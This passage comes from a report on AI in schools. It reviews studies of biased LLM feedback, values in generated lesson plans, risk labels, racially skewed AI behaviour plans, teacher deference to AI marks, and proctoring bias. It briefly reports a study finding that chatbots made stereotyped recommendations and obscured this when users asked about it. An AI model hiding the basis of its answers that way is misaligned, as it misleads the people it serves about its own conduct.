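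*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of newer models, with 243,000 multiple-choice answers from six models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models read a short case and answered questions such as how ambitious a student's plans after school should be. Their answers differed significantly from those for "a student" with no description in 111 (14.7%) of 756 combinations of student group, type of decision and amount of information.

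With almost no information except the student's background, the models rated the prospects of low-income students 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than those of an undescribed student, and the prospects of affluent students 0.39 points higher. The average effect of a description fell from 0.19 points when the case was vague to 0.07 when it included grades and attendance figures. For income and class, it fell from 0.31 points with no other information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. The models seem to rely on a group's reputation mainly when they have little other information, although the effect didn't disappear when they had more.

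These researchers all tested general models with their own prompts, but schools mostly buy products whose hidden instructions could reduce or increase the differences. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children, tested such products and found racial bias. The companies disputed the finding or could not reproduce it.

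### The same habits in human teachers

Research on teachers has found several of the same patterns. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which teachers, especially white teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism for fear of appearing racist. Other studies found that teachers expected less of English learners and students with learning disabilities. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up human biases, which is the simplest explanation for much of what her team found.

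Models don't copy every human bias. Adamczyk and colleagues found that models rated poorer students low and Asian students high, as expected. But in college counselling, the models rated Black girls 0.37 points above a student whose identity wasn't described, whereas teachers tend to underestimate Black students. When a case described a student in vague negative terms, such as "disengaged", the models rated nearly every group above the student with no described identity. Developers train models to avoid offensive replies, which may make the models cautious, much like a teacher who is afraid of seeming racist, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

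None of these studies asked teachers to respond to the same essays or students, so they can't show whether a school that switches to AI feedback gets more bias or less. A teacher who expects too little of a student in September may change her mind by December, but a model's feedback can't adjust this way if it starts from the identity label each time, unless the software keeps a record of the student's work.

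### When adapting to a student is support

There are strong reasons to personalise feedback. Students need different things, and many educators think that acknowledging students' cultures makes them more engaged at school. Tan and Phalen told Fox News, for its article *Survey finds 1-in-5 students connected to AI romance*, that they don't want standardised feedback for every student, but they worry about praise that replaces useful criticism.

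A defender of labels could add that they carry real information. English learners are more likely than other students to have trouble with verb tenses, so a tutor that knows the label can make a better guess. But the guess loses most of its value once the tutor has read the student's work. Suppose 60% of English learners have this trouble, against 20% of other students. Suppose also that students who have it write an essay with no tense errors 5% of the time, and students who don't have it do so 90% of the time. After an error-free essay, the chance that an English learner has trouble with tenses is

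0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.08

or 8%, and the same calculation for other students gives 1%. The label was worth 40 percentage points before anyone read the essay and about 6 afterwards. The models in the essay study had the whole essay in front of them, so the label should have made little difference to what they said about tenses, and none to whether they mentioned missing evidence.

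A need that a teacher has checked is a better basis for adapting feedback than a student's identity. Sparks describes Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach and avoids giving it background details about students. She might tell it instead that a student usually writes one to three sentences and that the goal is four or five. This tailors the feedback to that child, and the teacher can check and revise the goal. She wouldn't judge a student's writing by motivation, because motivation can change with the topic.

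An official designation can cover students with different needs. "Learning disability" covers a student who reads slowly and one who reads easily but can't keep numbers in order, and only the slow reader is likely to benefit from shorter sentences. "English learner" covers a recent arrival and a student who is nearly fluent. In each case, a school has verified the designation but not the need a model infers from it.

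A student's request can justify a response that would otherwise rely on a stereotype. Weissburg and colleagues found that models often replied in Spanish to English prompts that described the student as Hispanic. Replying in Spanish is helpful if the student asks for it. The same applies when a student asks for comments only on the argument, or for an example about football.

Following a student's request isn't always right, since a good tutor would often refuse to give a student the answer. Mentioning an identity also isn't the same as making a request. A student who mentions her church while asking about plumbing hasn't asked for a Christian explanation. It is also hard for a student to tell whether a model has followed her request or reacted to something else. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots made racially stereotyped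 recommendations whether users revealed their identity deliberately or by accident, and that the chatbots' answers obscured this when users asked about it.

Culture is the hardest case because cultural references can help when they come from knowledge of the student. If a boy writes that he looks after his brothers after school, suggesting that he use this as evidence against compulsory community service is a way of taking his life seriously. But GPT-4o suggested "family responsibilities" as an example to a student described only as Hispanic. GPT-3.5 told a student described as female that volunteering could benefit "girls like us", claiming an experience it doesn't have. Weissburg and colleagues cite evidence that students do better with a teacher they can relate to, but it would be a mistake to assume that this extends to a program imitating one.

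It seems reasonable to let a tutor adapt to what a student has done or asked for, and to use a group label only until it has better evidence. The label should affect the tutor's explanations but not its standards. For example, a tutor might offer a recent immigrant a glossary in the first lesson but still ask for a counterargument.

Removing every label wouldn't make the feedback neutral, because a model still has some default way of treating a student. In the essay study, words associated with low achievement, such as "error" and "unclear", made up 13.0% of the comments for students described as low achievers, 6.4% for high achievers, and 10.6% when the prompt didn't describe the student. By this measure, the models treated an undescribed student more like a low achiever.

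## Values in AI-generated curriculum and lesson material

Language models have default lesson content as well as default assumptions about students. A teacher who asks for a lesson without describing her class still gets a particular set of facts, people and tasks, and she may not notice what the model could have offered instead.

Suppose she asks for a 50-minute lesson on the atomic bombing of Hiroshima for 14-year-olds. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two attacks, and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs were needed to end the war. The model could produce either of these drafts, and every fact in both could be accurate.

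| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Included | President Truman's announcement, estimates of US deaths in an invasion | Truman's announcement, a survivor's account |
| Left out | Survivors, the Soviet declaration of war | Estimates of deaths in an invasion, Japan's war in China |
| Framing question | Why did Truman have to drop the bomb? | Why did the United States bomb a city when Japan was already beaten? |
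| Task | List three reasons Truman gave | Use both sources to argue for an answer |

Each row involves a different value assumption. What a lesson includes depends on whose experience counts as evidence. Omissions are harder to spot, because a student who has never heard of the Soviet declaration of war can't ask about it. Both framing questions assume an answer to part of the dispute. The first task treats history as something to remember and the second as something to argue about. Changing one row doesn't change the others, so a teacher who adds a survivor's account to the first draft still has a leading question and a recall exercise.

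### Civics lessons from three chatbots

Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, measured what generated lessons leave out and what kind of thinking they require. In August 2024 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to write a lesson plan for each of the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum, then a "highly interactive" plan for each. They kept the prompts short because most of the ten history teachers they consulted would have written something similar. The chatbots produced 310 plans with 2,230 activities. Two of the researchers coded every plan, the other two checked the codes, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

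For thinking, they used Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that teachers have used since the 1950s.

| Level | Example from the plans | Share of activities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Discuss what you already know about elections | 45.3 |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 20.7 |
| Apply | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 24.4 |
| Analyse | Examine how cartoons portray political and private life | 3.8 |
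| Evaluate | Judge from documents how far Native Americans influenced US government | 1.4 |
| Create | Invent a conflict between state and federal protections | 4.4 |

Asking for a highly interactive lesson reduced the share of Gemini's activities at the lowest level from 61% to 43% but didn't increase the share at the top three levels. Nearly half of Gemini's activities at those top levels were in optional extension work, where 85% of activities reached them, compared with 9% in class. The coding method exaggerates this gap because the researchers gave each list of options a single code, based on its most demanding option, and Gemini's extension sections were often lists.

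The content analysis used a four-level scale by the education scholar James Banks. A lesson at the lowest level mentions a few notable people from marginalised groups. The second level adds these groups' history without changing the main story, the third retells events from their point of view, and the fourth has students act on a social problem. About 94% of activities had no multicultural content at all. Nearly all the rest were at the second level, with one at the third and none at the fourth.

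Some of the omissions are hard to defend. Lesson plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments that followed the war but left out Frederick Douglass, Ida B. Wells and Martin Luther King. A ChatGPT plan on equal protection across race, gender and disability didn't mention the Americans with Disabilities Act.

The 94% figure is less informative because ten of the 53 standards concern the structure of state and local government, and many activities were warm-ups or summaries. Banks's scale also has a value assumption, since it ranks social action above knowledge. A teacher who wants 13-year-olds to learn how a court works before they campaign to change it would rank lessons differently.

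The study also didn't include any teacher-written plans to compare with the chatbots'. In *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, Trust and Maloy nevertheless conclude that relying on chatbots doesn't lead to more engaging or effective learning than existing techniques. Their data can't show this, because they didn't observe any classes. Existing materials may be no better. In *I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords*, Clark and van Kessel (2024) point out that the lessons teachers find on online marketplaces can contain harmful narratives about subjects such as the civil rights movement.

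Gemini produced no plans for seven standards, including ones on elections and political protest. Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections that year, when many countries were voting. The omission came from company policy rather than patterns in the training data, and it removed a central topic from a civics course.

### Characters, countries and languages

Generated reading passages and word problems need characters. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025) examines the characters that five leading models invent when the prompt doesn't specify anyone's race or gender. The team estimated the characters' race and gender from their names and pronouns, then looked for groups that were missing, stereotyped or mostly in subordinate roles. Their material included about 150,000 stories about education, each 100 words long.

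Shieh and colleagues found that Juan was a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once in Claude's stories. They found harmful portrayals of every non-dominant US group they studied. They did not measure the stories' effect on readers. The pattern could matter to a student named Juan who reads dozens of such passages a year, though a single story about a boy called Juan who needs help with fractions does no harm. The first version of the study was published in April 2024, so the models are old, and newer ones may portray characters differently.

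Leaving identity out of the prompt might help with feedback on essays, but it can't solve this problem, because these prompts didn't mention identity. A teacher can solve the problem for one worksheet by choosing the names herself.

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to nationality. "Global Majority" roughly covers the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and representational harms are portrayals that demean a group or leave it out. Trust and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots did worse on the history of some regions, notably Sub-Saharan Africa.

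A likely reason is that models learn from whatever text exists. Much of the English-language record of the Mau Mau uprising in 1950s Kenya, for example, comes from British officials and newspapers. If a Kenyan teacher asks for a lesson on the uprising, the model may call it "the Emergency", as the colonial government did, without mentioning that only one side used the term. If the teacher asks for the lesson in Kikuyu, the wording may be poor and the examples may still come from English sources, because models are trained on far less text in Kikuyu than in English. It is uncertain how much this affects lessons. Trust and colleagues mention a divide between dominant and less dominant languages, but all their lesson plans were in English.

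### Who chooses the content

The content a general chatbot produces depends on the company's training data and rules and on the teacher's prompt. Massachusetts includes elections in its curriculum, but that did not affect what Google allowed Gemini to discuss.

England has a public alternative in Aila, a lesson-planning assistant run by Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that also publishes about 13,000 free teaching resources for the national curriculum. According to Oak's entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, Aila retrieves similar lessons from Oak's collection, which teachers wrote and checked, while a general model, listed as OpenAI's GPT-4o, handles the conversation. Oak also tells teachers how the retrieval works and has model curriculum plans for each subject. A historian who dislikes Oak's lesson on Hiroshima could therefore name the lesson and ask for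 a correction, which nobody can do with GPT-4o's training data. But GPT-4o still writes the new text, so its defaults can fill any gaps Oak's lessons leave.

Oak isn't fully independent of ministers. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ian Bauckham to stand down as Oak chair* that the Department for Education appointed Tom Campbell to succeed Bauckham, who is also chief regulator of Ofqual. Bauckham had therefore led both the exams regulator and the body that publishes model lessons. A government could influence the lessons by choosing who runs Oak, though this isn't evidence that anyone interfered with them.

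El Salvador's government has gone further by contracting with an AI company. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would bring its Grok chatbot to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students over two years (xAI, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan*, teachers will also use xAI's tools for lesson planning and grading. xAI promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring and said it would develop the system and new datasets with the government. It did not say in the announcement who approves the content or how Grok will handle politically sensitive questions.

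Those details matter because the government already has strong views about what schools should teach. *El Salvador to use Elon Musk's Grok in public education*, a news report carried by LexisNexis, describes President Nayib Bukele's school reform, which stresses discipline and courtesy and bans "inclusive language". The army massacred civilians at El Mozote in 1981, during the country's civil war. A government that controls the tutor could soften the account of that history in every school at once, and so could the company. Neither has been shown to have done so.

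The results so far don't settle whether Grok works. Martínez (2026), in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*, reports that Musk wrote on 30 August 2026 that Grok was providing schooling in El Salvador, and that Bukele promised "great news" within a week. Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, reports that Bukele then announced that students at 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had matched the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden on a version of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds.

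The pilot had run for a little over a year, so it began before the agreement with xAI. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) traces the tutors to a reform backed by the World Bank that started in ten schools in 2024. The reform also included teacher training and new resources. It is therefore unclear how much of the result, if any, is due to Grok. The World Bank warned that the tested schools don't represent the whole system. High scores in reading, maths and science wouldn't show how the tutor handles El Mozote in any case.

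### Time saved and omissions missed

The practical defence of generated lessons is that they are only drafts. A teacher can add Ida B. Wells to a lesson in a minute and spend the rest of the time she saves on her students.

There is good evidence that Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, saves teachers time. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, commissioned a randomised trial of Aila in autumn 2025. Its press release, *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, reports a sample of 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. For ten weeks, one group could use Aila and the other couldn't, though both could use other AI tools. The Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, and the comparison group spent 3 hours and 19 minutes. The full summary, *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce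 the time teachers spend*, adds that independent assessors found the Aila group's resources no worse than the comparison group's.

The saving of 49 minutes is surprisingly large, because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons. If those lessons normally took an average amount of preparation, they accounted for about 14 minutes a week, so Aila could not have saved more than that. Perhaps teachers reserved Aila for lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take much longer. The times also came from teachers' own diaries, and people who know they are testing a time-saving tool may record less time.

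An earlier trial of ChatGPT, which involved 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT*, raises a similar question. The foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that weekly preparation for science lessons took 56.2 minutes with ChatGPT and 81.5 without it, and that a panel that didn't know which resources came from which group saw no loss of quality. But Tes reports that teachers used ChatGPT for only a third of these lessons, most often for one activity in each. If those lessons took a third of the preparation time, or about 27 minutes, a saving of 25 would leave almost no time to prepare them. The foundation rates both trials highly for reliability, and it seems safe to conclude that the tools save some time, though perhaps less than the headline figures.

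Neither trial tested whether editing corrects the values in a draft. Many teachers in the Aila trial adapted its output, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to correct. Aila helped most with unfamiliar topics and saved the most time for new teachers and those less confident in their subject, who are also the least likely to notice that the Soviet declaration of war is missing. Trust and colleagues cite a study in which teachers adapting lessons they found online mostly adjusted them to their students' needs, interests and abilities, and seldom improved the quality or diversity of the content. Only two of the ten teachers Trust and colleagues consulted would have asked the chatbot to revise its first plan.

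Teachers could use some of the time saved to check plans better. A teacher who spent ten of her 49 minutes comparing a plan with a good textbook would still finish earlier than before.

### Balance without neutrality

Like a tutor's optimisation goal, a lesson on Hiroshima cannot be neutral. Historians have written thousands of pages about the bombing, and someone has to judge which three or so sources matter most for a 50-minute lesson. Refusing a topic, as Gemini did with lessons on elections, isn't neutral either. Choosing tasks also involves a value judgement, because time spent on dates leaves less time for argument.

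This argument is sound, but some lessons are still fairer than others. A lesson could ask whether the United States should have used the atomic bomb, give the best evidence on each side, and include both the casualty estimates for an invasion and a survivor's account. People who disagree about Truman's decision could all accept it as a fair start. The lesson could also end with a note to the teacher that it leaves out Japan's war in China. This would open the omission to challenge without requiring anyone to agree on what the lesson should have included.

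Balance is appropriate only for disputes that are still open, and somebody must judge which those are. Whether the atomic bomb ended the war is still debated, but the Holocaust is an established fact, and a lesson that gave historians and deniers equal time would be false even if it looked even-handed. When El Salvador made its agreement, Grok was under investigation in France over alleged Holocaust-denying comments. A government may be tempted to make the opposite mistake and treat open questions about its own past as settled.

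Disclosure also works less well when the model writes the note itself. A chatbot that left the Soviet declaration of war out of the lesson may leave it out again when asked what is missing. Oak's published lessons give teachers a fixed reference for checking a plan. El Salvador could offer its teachers and parents the same by publishing the materials and instructions that Grok uses, starting with those on the civil war.

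## Effects of scores, labels and monitoring on teachers and students

Unlike a generated lesson, which affects a whole class, a risk score or cheating flag is about one student, and the adults who see it may start to treat that student differently.

Suppose Rosa's counsellor sees her risk score of 34%, expects her to struggle and moves her to an easier maths class. The class skips quadratic equations, so Rosa does badly on the state algebra test in spring. The district adds that result to her file, her score rises to 41%, and the counsellor concludes that the software was right about her. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that brings about the events that seem to confirm it. A warning can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. If the counsellor finds Rosa a tutor and she graduates on time, the warning will look like a false alarm in her record.

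For the harmful version to happen, the label has to lower the counsellor's expectations, those expectations have to change what the counsellor does, and that change has to make Rosa do worse. Her record is then very unlikely to show the cause, because schools store results but seldom the reasons for them. The evidence for the first three steps is much less certain.

### Teachers who expected a growth spurt

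*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment at Oak School, a US public elementary school. The researchers picked certain children at random and told teachers that a test had shown these children were about to make a spurt in intellectual growth. The table shows how much the children's IQ scores rose over a year.

| Grade | Labelled children | Their average gain | Other children's average gain |
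|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 |

The overall advantage of 3.8 points comes mostly from 19 children in the two youngest grades. The test seems to have measured young children poorly, since first- and second-graders without the label gained 27 points on its reasoning section. In a footnote, Rosenthal and Jacobson report that a repeat of the experiment in two Midwestern schools showed no advantage in total IQ. On reasoning, labelled boys in those schools gained more than other boys, and labelled girls gained less than other girls. The pattern at Oak School was the reverse.

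Later reviews mostly found smaller effects. Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect* describes Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 such experiments, which found a small effect on average and a substantial one only when teachers received the label before forming their own impressions. Two weeks with the children was enough to override the label's effect. This is a reason to worry about systems like Wisconsin's, whose main users were counsellors receiving ninth-graders they had never met.

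Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, argue that teachers' expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. For example, a teacher who expects a student to fail an algebra test has usually seen the student's earlier work in algebra. After reviewing 35 years of research, they conclude that self-fulfilling effects do occur but are typically small and may fade over time, though they may be powerful for students from stigmatised groups. If so, the effect could be larger than average among the students whom risk scores flag most often.

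None of this research tests a risk score directly. Rosenthal and Jacobson only raised teachers' expectations, whereas a red label would lower them. The Wisconsin study is the closest test of the whole sequence from label to student outcome, and it found no sign that a red label lowered graduation rates among students near the cut-off.

### How the wording of a label changes expectations

In *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems on Teachers’ Stereotypes* (2025), Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche asked 413 German teachers to read the same description of a fictitious student with learning problems. One group saw no diagnosis, one saw "learning disability", and one saw "special learning needs", the official term that replaced it. The older label lowered some of the teachers' long-term expectations and led more of them to recommend a special school. The newer label made teachers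 more inclined to foster the student's academic performance.

This gives some support to EAB's decision to rename its risk scores as support levels. But the two German terms aren't quite synonyms. The criteria for the older diagnosis include weaker cognitive functioning, so teachers may have responded to that difference rather than to the tone of the words. They also knew the label was a formal diagnosis, and a counsellor might take a computer's score more or less seriously than a specialist's judgement.

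Kashikar and colleagues measured teachers' intentions, not their actions. Classroom research going back to Brophy and Good in 1970 describes teachers treating students differently, and giving them different opportunities to learn, depending on what they expect of each student. These observations can't easily separate the effect of a teacher's expectations from the effect of the student's work, which the teacher has also seen.

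### What students and officials say about risk labels

Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, the Wisconsin students who wrote about the state's dropout scores, describe what a label means to them, not a measured effect. They learned of the system only when a reporter contacted them in their junior year, and neither describes seeing their own score. In The Markup, Newton says that the words "high risk" target students of colour and do nothing to motivate them to graduate. Townsend objects to labels that make people "feel less than". Both are Black, and both were shocked that the state used race to predict their futures.

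Townsend also describes a counsellor who wouldn't recommend her for Advanced Placement classes because she had struggled in earlier courses. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and Townsend was enjoying two of the classes when she wrote. The risk score wasn't involved, but the story shows how an adult's expectation can keep a student out of a course, and how easily the adult can be wrong.

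Officials' accounts suggest that many of the labels went unread and so had little chance to change teachers' expectations. Fewer than half of the Wisconsin districts in The Markup's survey said they used the predictions.

Specialists elsewhere share the students' concern. *Lost in Translation* (2022) reports interviews with education researchers and practitioners. One executive director said that many such systems tend to stigmatise students. An assistant professor worried that a teacher with limited time might spend it on other students instead of one predicted not to graduate. The early warning would then become a reason to give up on that student, but nobody in the interviews had measured whether teachers respond this way.

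### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Some software recommends how to treat students as well as labelling them. A behaviour intervention plan, for example, sets out how staff should respond when a child is disruptive or aggressive. In 2025 Common Sense Media asked two AI teaching assistants, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, to write such plans for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. According to Chalkbeat, the researchers ran the same prompt 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half male and half female.

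The plans for students with Black-coded names were more punitive overall. For Annie, Gemini suggested "consistent non-escalating responses" and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it suggested "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for desired behaviours. For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, without mentioning positive reinforcement.

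Google and MagicSchool said they couldn't replicate the finding. While it did more testing, Google nevertheless switched off the shortcut that prompted teachers to generate these plans. MagicSchool said it already warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names.

The three examples are weak evidence by themselves, because a language model can write a different plan each time even for the same name. The claim depends on the pattern across 100 plans, but Chalkbeat gives no figure for the size of the difference. The companies' failure to replicate the pattern is also hard to judge, because they didn't say how many plans they compared or how they scored them.

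If the pattern is real, teachers won't find it by checking each plan on its own. Kareem's teacher sees a sensible paragraph about clear expectations and has no reason to generate a plan for Annie. Leaving out the name, as MagicSchool advises, removes one cue but doesn't make the plan good. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to generate behaviour plans with AI, because a plan should draw on many sources of information gathered over a long period and the software has only a short prompt. This objection would apply even if the plans were identical for every name.

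### Whether teachers correct a mark they think came from AI

Schools often answer worries about AI by promising that a teacher has the final say. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well this works. They showed more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong suggested mark, and told some that a person had given the mark and others that AI had (Monash University, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*). The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, but the work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other (PsyPost).

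The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one. When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI ended up, on average, 22% further from the correct mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. When the suggested mark was too generous, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

Monash's headline is too broad, because teachers deferred more to AI when the student stood to lose, not in general. The experiment also compared two sources of bad advice, so it doesn't show that teachers mark worse with AI than with no suggestion.

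Like other people, teachers sometimes rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A teacher with 120 essays to return by Monday is in a similar position if accepting an AI's mark takes one click but changing it requires a written reason.

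Teachers interviewed for *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) said they wouldn't fully trust AI's decisions and wanted to be able to override them. The Greek results suggest that people who say this may still correct AI's decisions too little. Many of the teachers also feared that students would trust AI more than them. One teacher with 15 years' experience thought a class might accept AI's choice of groups more readily because students know teachers use groups to separate troublemakers. But the students said they would trust a human teacher over AI and wanted teachers to remain the gatekeepers of the classroom.

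### Exam monitoring starts from suspicion

Dropout scoring starts from the premise that a student may need help, whereas exam-monitoring software treats everyone who sits the exam as a possible cheat. The software looks for behaviour that departs from what its developers consider normal. It can flag innocent behaviour, such as looking down to think, just as an AI-text detector can flag honest work.

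*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) examined how Respondus Monitor, a widely used product, treated 357 students in four science and maths-related courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The software flags suspicious moments and gives every student a low, medium or high priority for review, placing high-priority recordings at the top of the instructor's list. The researchers classified students' skin tone from photographs and averaged the software's output for each group.

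| | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Exam time with a face detected (%) | 78 | 87 | 92 |
| Exam time flagged (%) | 7.64 | 3.33 | 1.56 |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the gap between the darker and lighter groups, which suggests that the software failed to detect faces that were there. Women with darker skin received the most flags, though this group included only 24 women.

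Yoder-Himes and colleagues also watched the recordings that were still available, from 298 students, to see whether some groups had cheated more. They saw signs of possible cheating by 12 students, none of them Black. The software, which was meant to identify such students, had given 8 of the 12 a low priority. Twelve cases are too few to compare groups, and the reviewers could see each student's skin tone. Still, nothing in the recordings suggests that the students with the most flags had cheated more than others.

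Lighting may explain part of the gap, since students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind or beside them. The researchers doubt that it explains much because the difference was only just statistically significant, but significance doesn't measure the size of a difference. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), a separate technical study of monitoring software, also found that the software flagged some skin tones more readily than others.

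It is unclear how many students suffered as a result, because Yoder-Himes and colleagues have no data on what instructors did with the flags. In the university's records of reported cheating, the software was never the main evidence and supported the accusation in only three cases. Instructors told the researchers informally that they often rely on the flags but rarely report cases to the college, so those cases would not appear in the records. The researchers also argue that telling darker-skinned students to use extra lighting reminds them of their race just before an exam and could lower their marks. This is plausible, but they didn't measure stress or performance.

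### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took online exams in 2020–21 with monitoring software from the company Proctorio. She regularly got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and sat her exams with a lamp shining in her face. The university denied that her skin colour was the cause, and she took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings aren't binding.

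In December 2022 the Institute found her suspicion plausible enough that the university would have to disprove it. The university had ten weeks to respond. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that Proctorio's external investigation wasn't public and that the university had given no information about how long other students took to log in.

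The university then produced its login data, and in October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. According to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), the Institute found that she had not experienced more problems than other students and that her delays had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses. The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

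Pocornie's supporters disputed the evidence. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that helped analyse the university's statistics, points out in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that one of the university's own professors wrote the report. The group also objects that the Institute looked only at Pocornie's case and not at how the software treats dark-skinned people in general.

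Whether proctoring software works equally well for everyone and whether skin tone caused a particular student's trouble are separate questions that can have different answers. Suppose software loses sight of light-skinned students for 8% of an exam and dark-skinned students for 22%, as in Louisville. Nearly two-thirds of the time lost by the dark-skinned group would be beyond what light-skinned students lose, but these figures couldn't show whether skin tone or a pair of glasses caused one student's trouble. The Institute had to decide about one student, so its ruling is little evidence of whether Proctorio works equally well for everyone. In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio accepts that face detection depends on lighting, which students have to arrange themselves.

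Pocornie did win on VU Amsterdam's handling of her complaint. Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the university took seven months to deal with it, a delay the Institute attributed to racial discrimination. In its statement *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and said it hadn't handled the complaint with sufficient care, but didn't call its conduct discrimination. The Institute didn't fault the university for failing to check the software for bias beforehand, because the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic.

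### Tutors who can use or ignore AI advice

Other tools advise the adult without judging the student. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested one with 783 human tutors who taught maths by online chat to 1,013 students in a southern US school district. The students were in grades 3 to 6 and mostly Hispanic. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all. The student sees only what the tutor sends.

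The researchers gave the tool to a random half of the tutors for seven weeks in spring 2024. Each lesson ended with a short test that students had to pass to move on.

| Students' tutors | Passed without the tool (%) | Passed with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 66 |
| Lowest-rated | 56 | 65 |
| Least experienced | 61 | 68 |

The weakest tutors did about as well with the tool as the best tutors did without it. Tutors who had the tool asked students to explain their reasoning more often and offered generic praise such as "Good job" less often. The researchers estimated that it cost about $20 per tutor per year.

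These figures include every session in which the tutor had access to the tool, whether or not they used it. The estimated gain from using it was 14 percentage points, which implies that tutors used it in roughly three sessions out of ten. The students' end-of-year maths scores didn't rise significantly. The researchers had planned to judge the tool by those scores, but most students moved between tutors who had it and tutors who didn't, so the trial was a poor test of longer-term learning. Students also rated their tutors no more or less caring. This is mildly reassuring about the tool's effect on their relationship, but students changed tutors so often that they had little chance to form one.

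University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) reports a similar result from a trial of FeedbackWriter, which suggests comments on essays and lets teaching assistants keep, edit or discard them. Among 354 economics students, those whose teaching assistants used it wrote better revisions than those who got purely human feedback, by about 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 69th percentile. Better revisions of one essay don't guarantee a better next essay, just as better practice scores in Turkey didn't lead to better exam results.

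Neither trial included a version in which AI replied to students directly, so neither can show how much the human's control over the final decision contributed to these gains. The Greek teachers also had that control, yet they left more of a harsh error in place when they thought it came from AI. One difference is that they started from a mark somebody else had proposed, whereas a CoPilot tutor asks for help and chooses among several replies. Some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for the child and simplified them. Tutors also find out quickly from the student's next message if they chose a bad reply, but a teacher who accepts a harsh mark may never hear about it unless the student complains.

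## Auditing educational AI and the law on it

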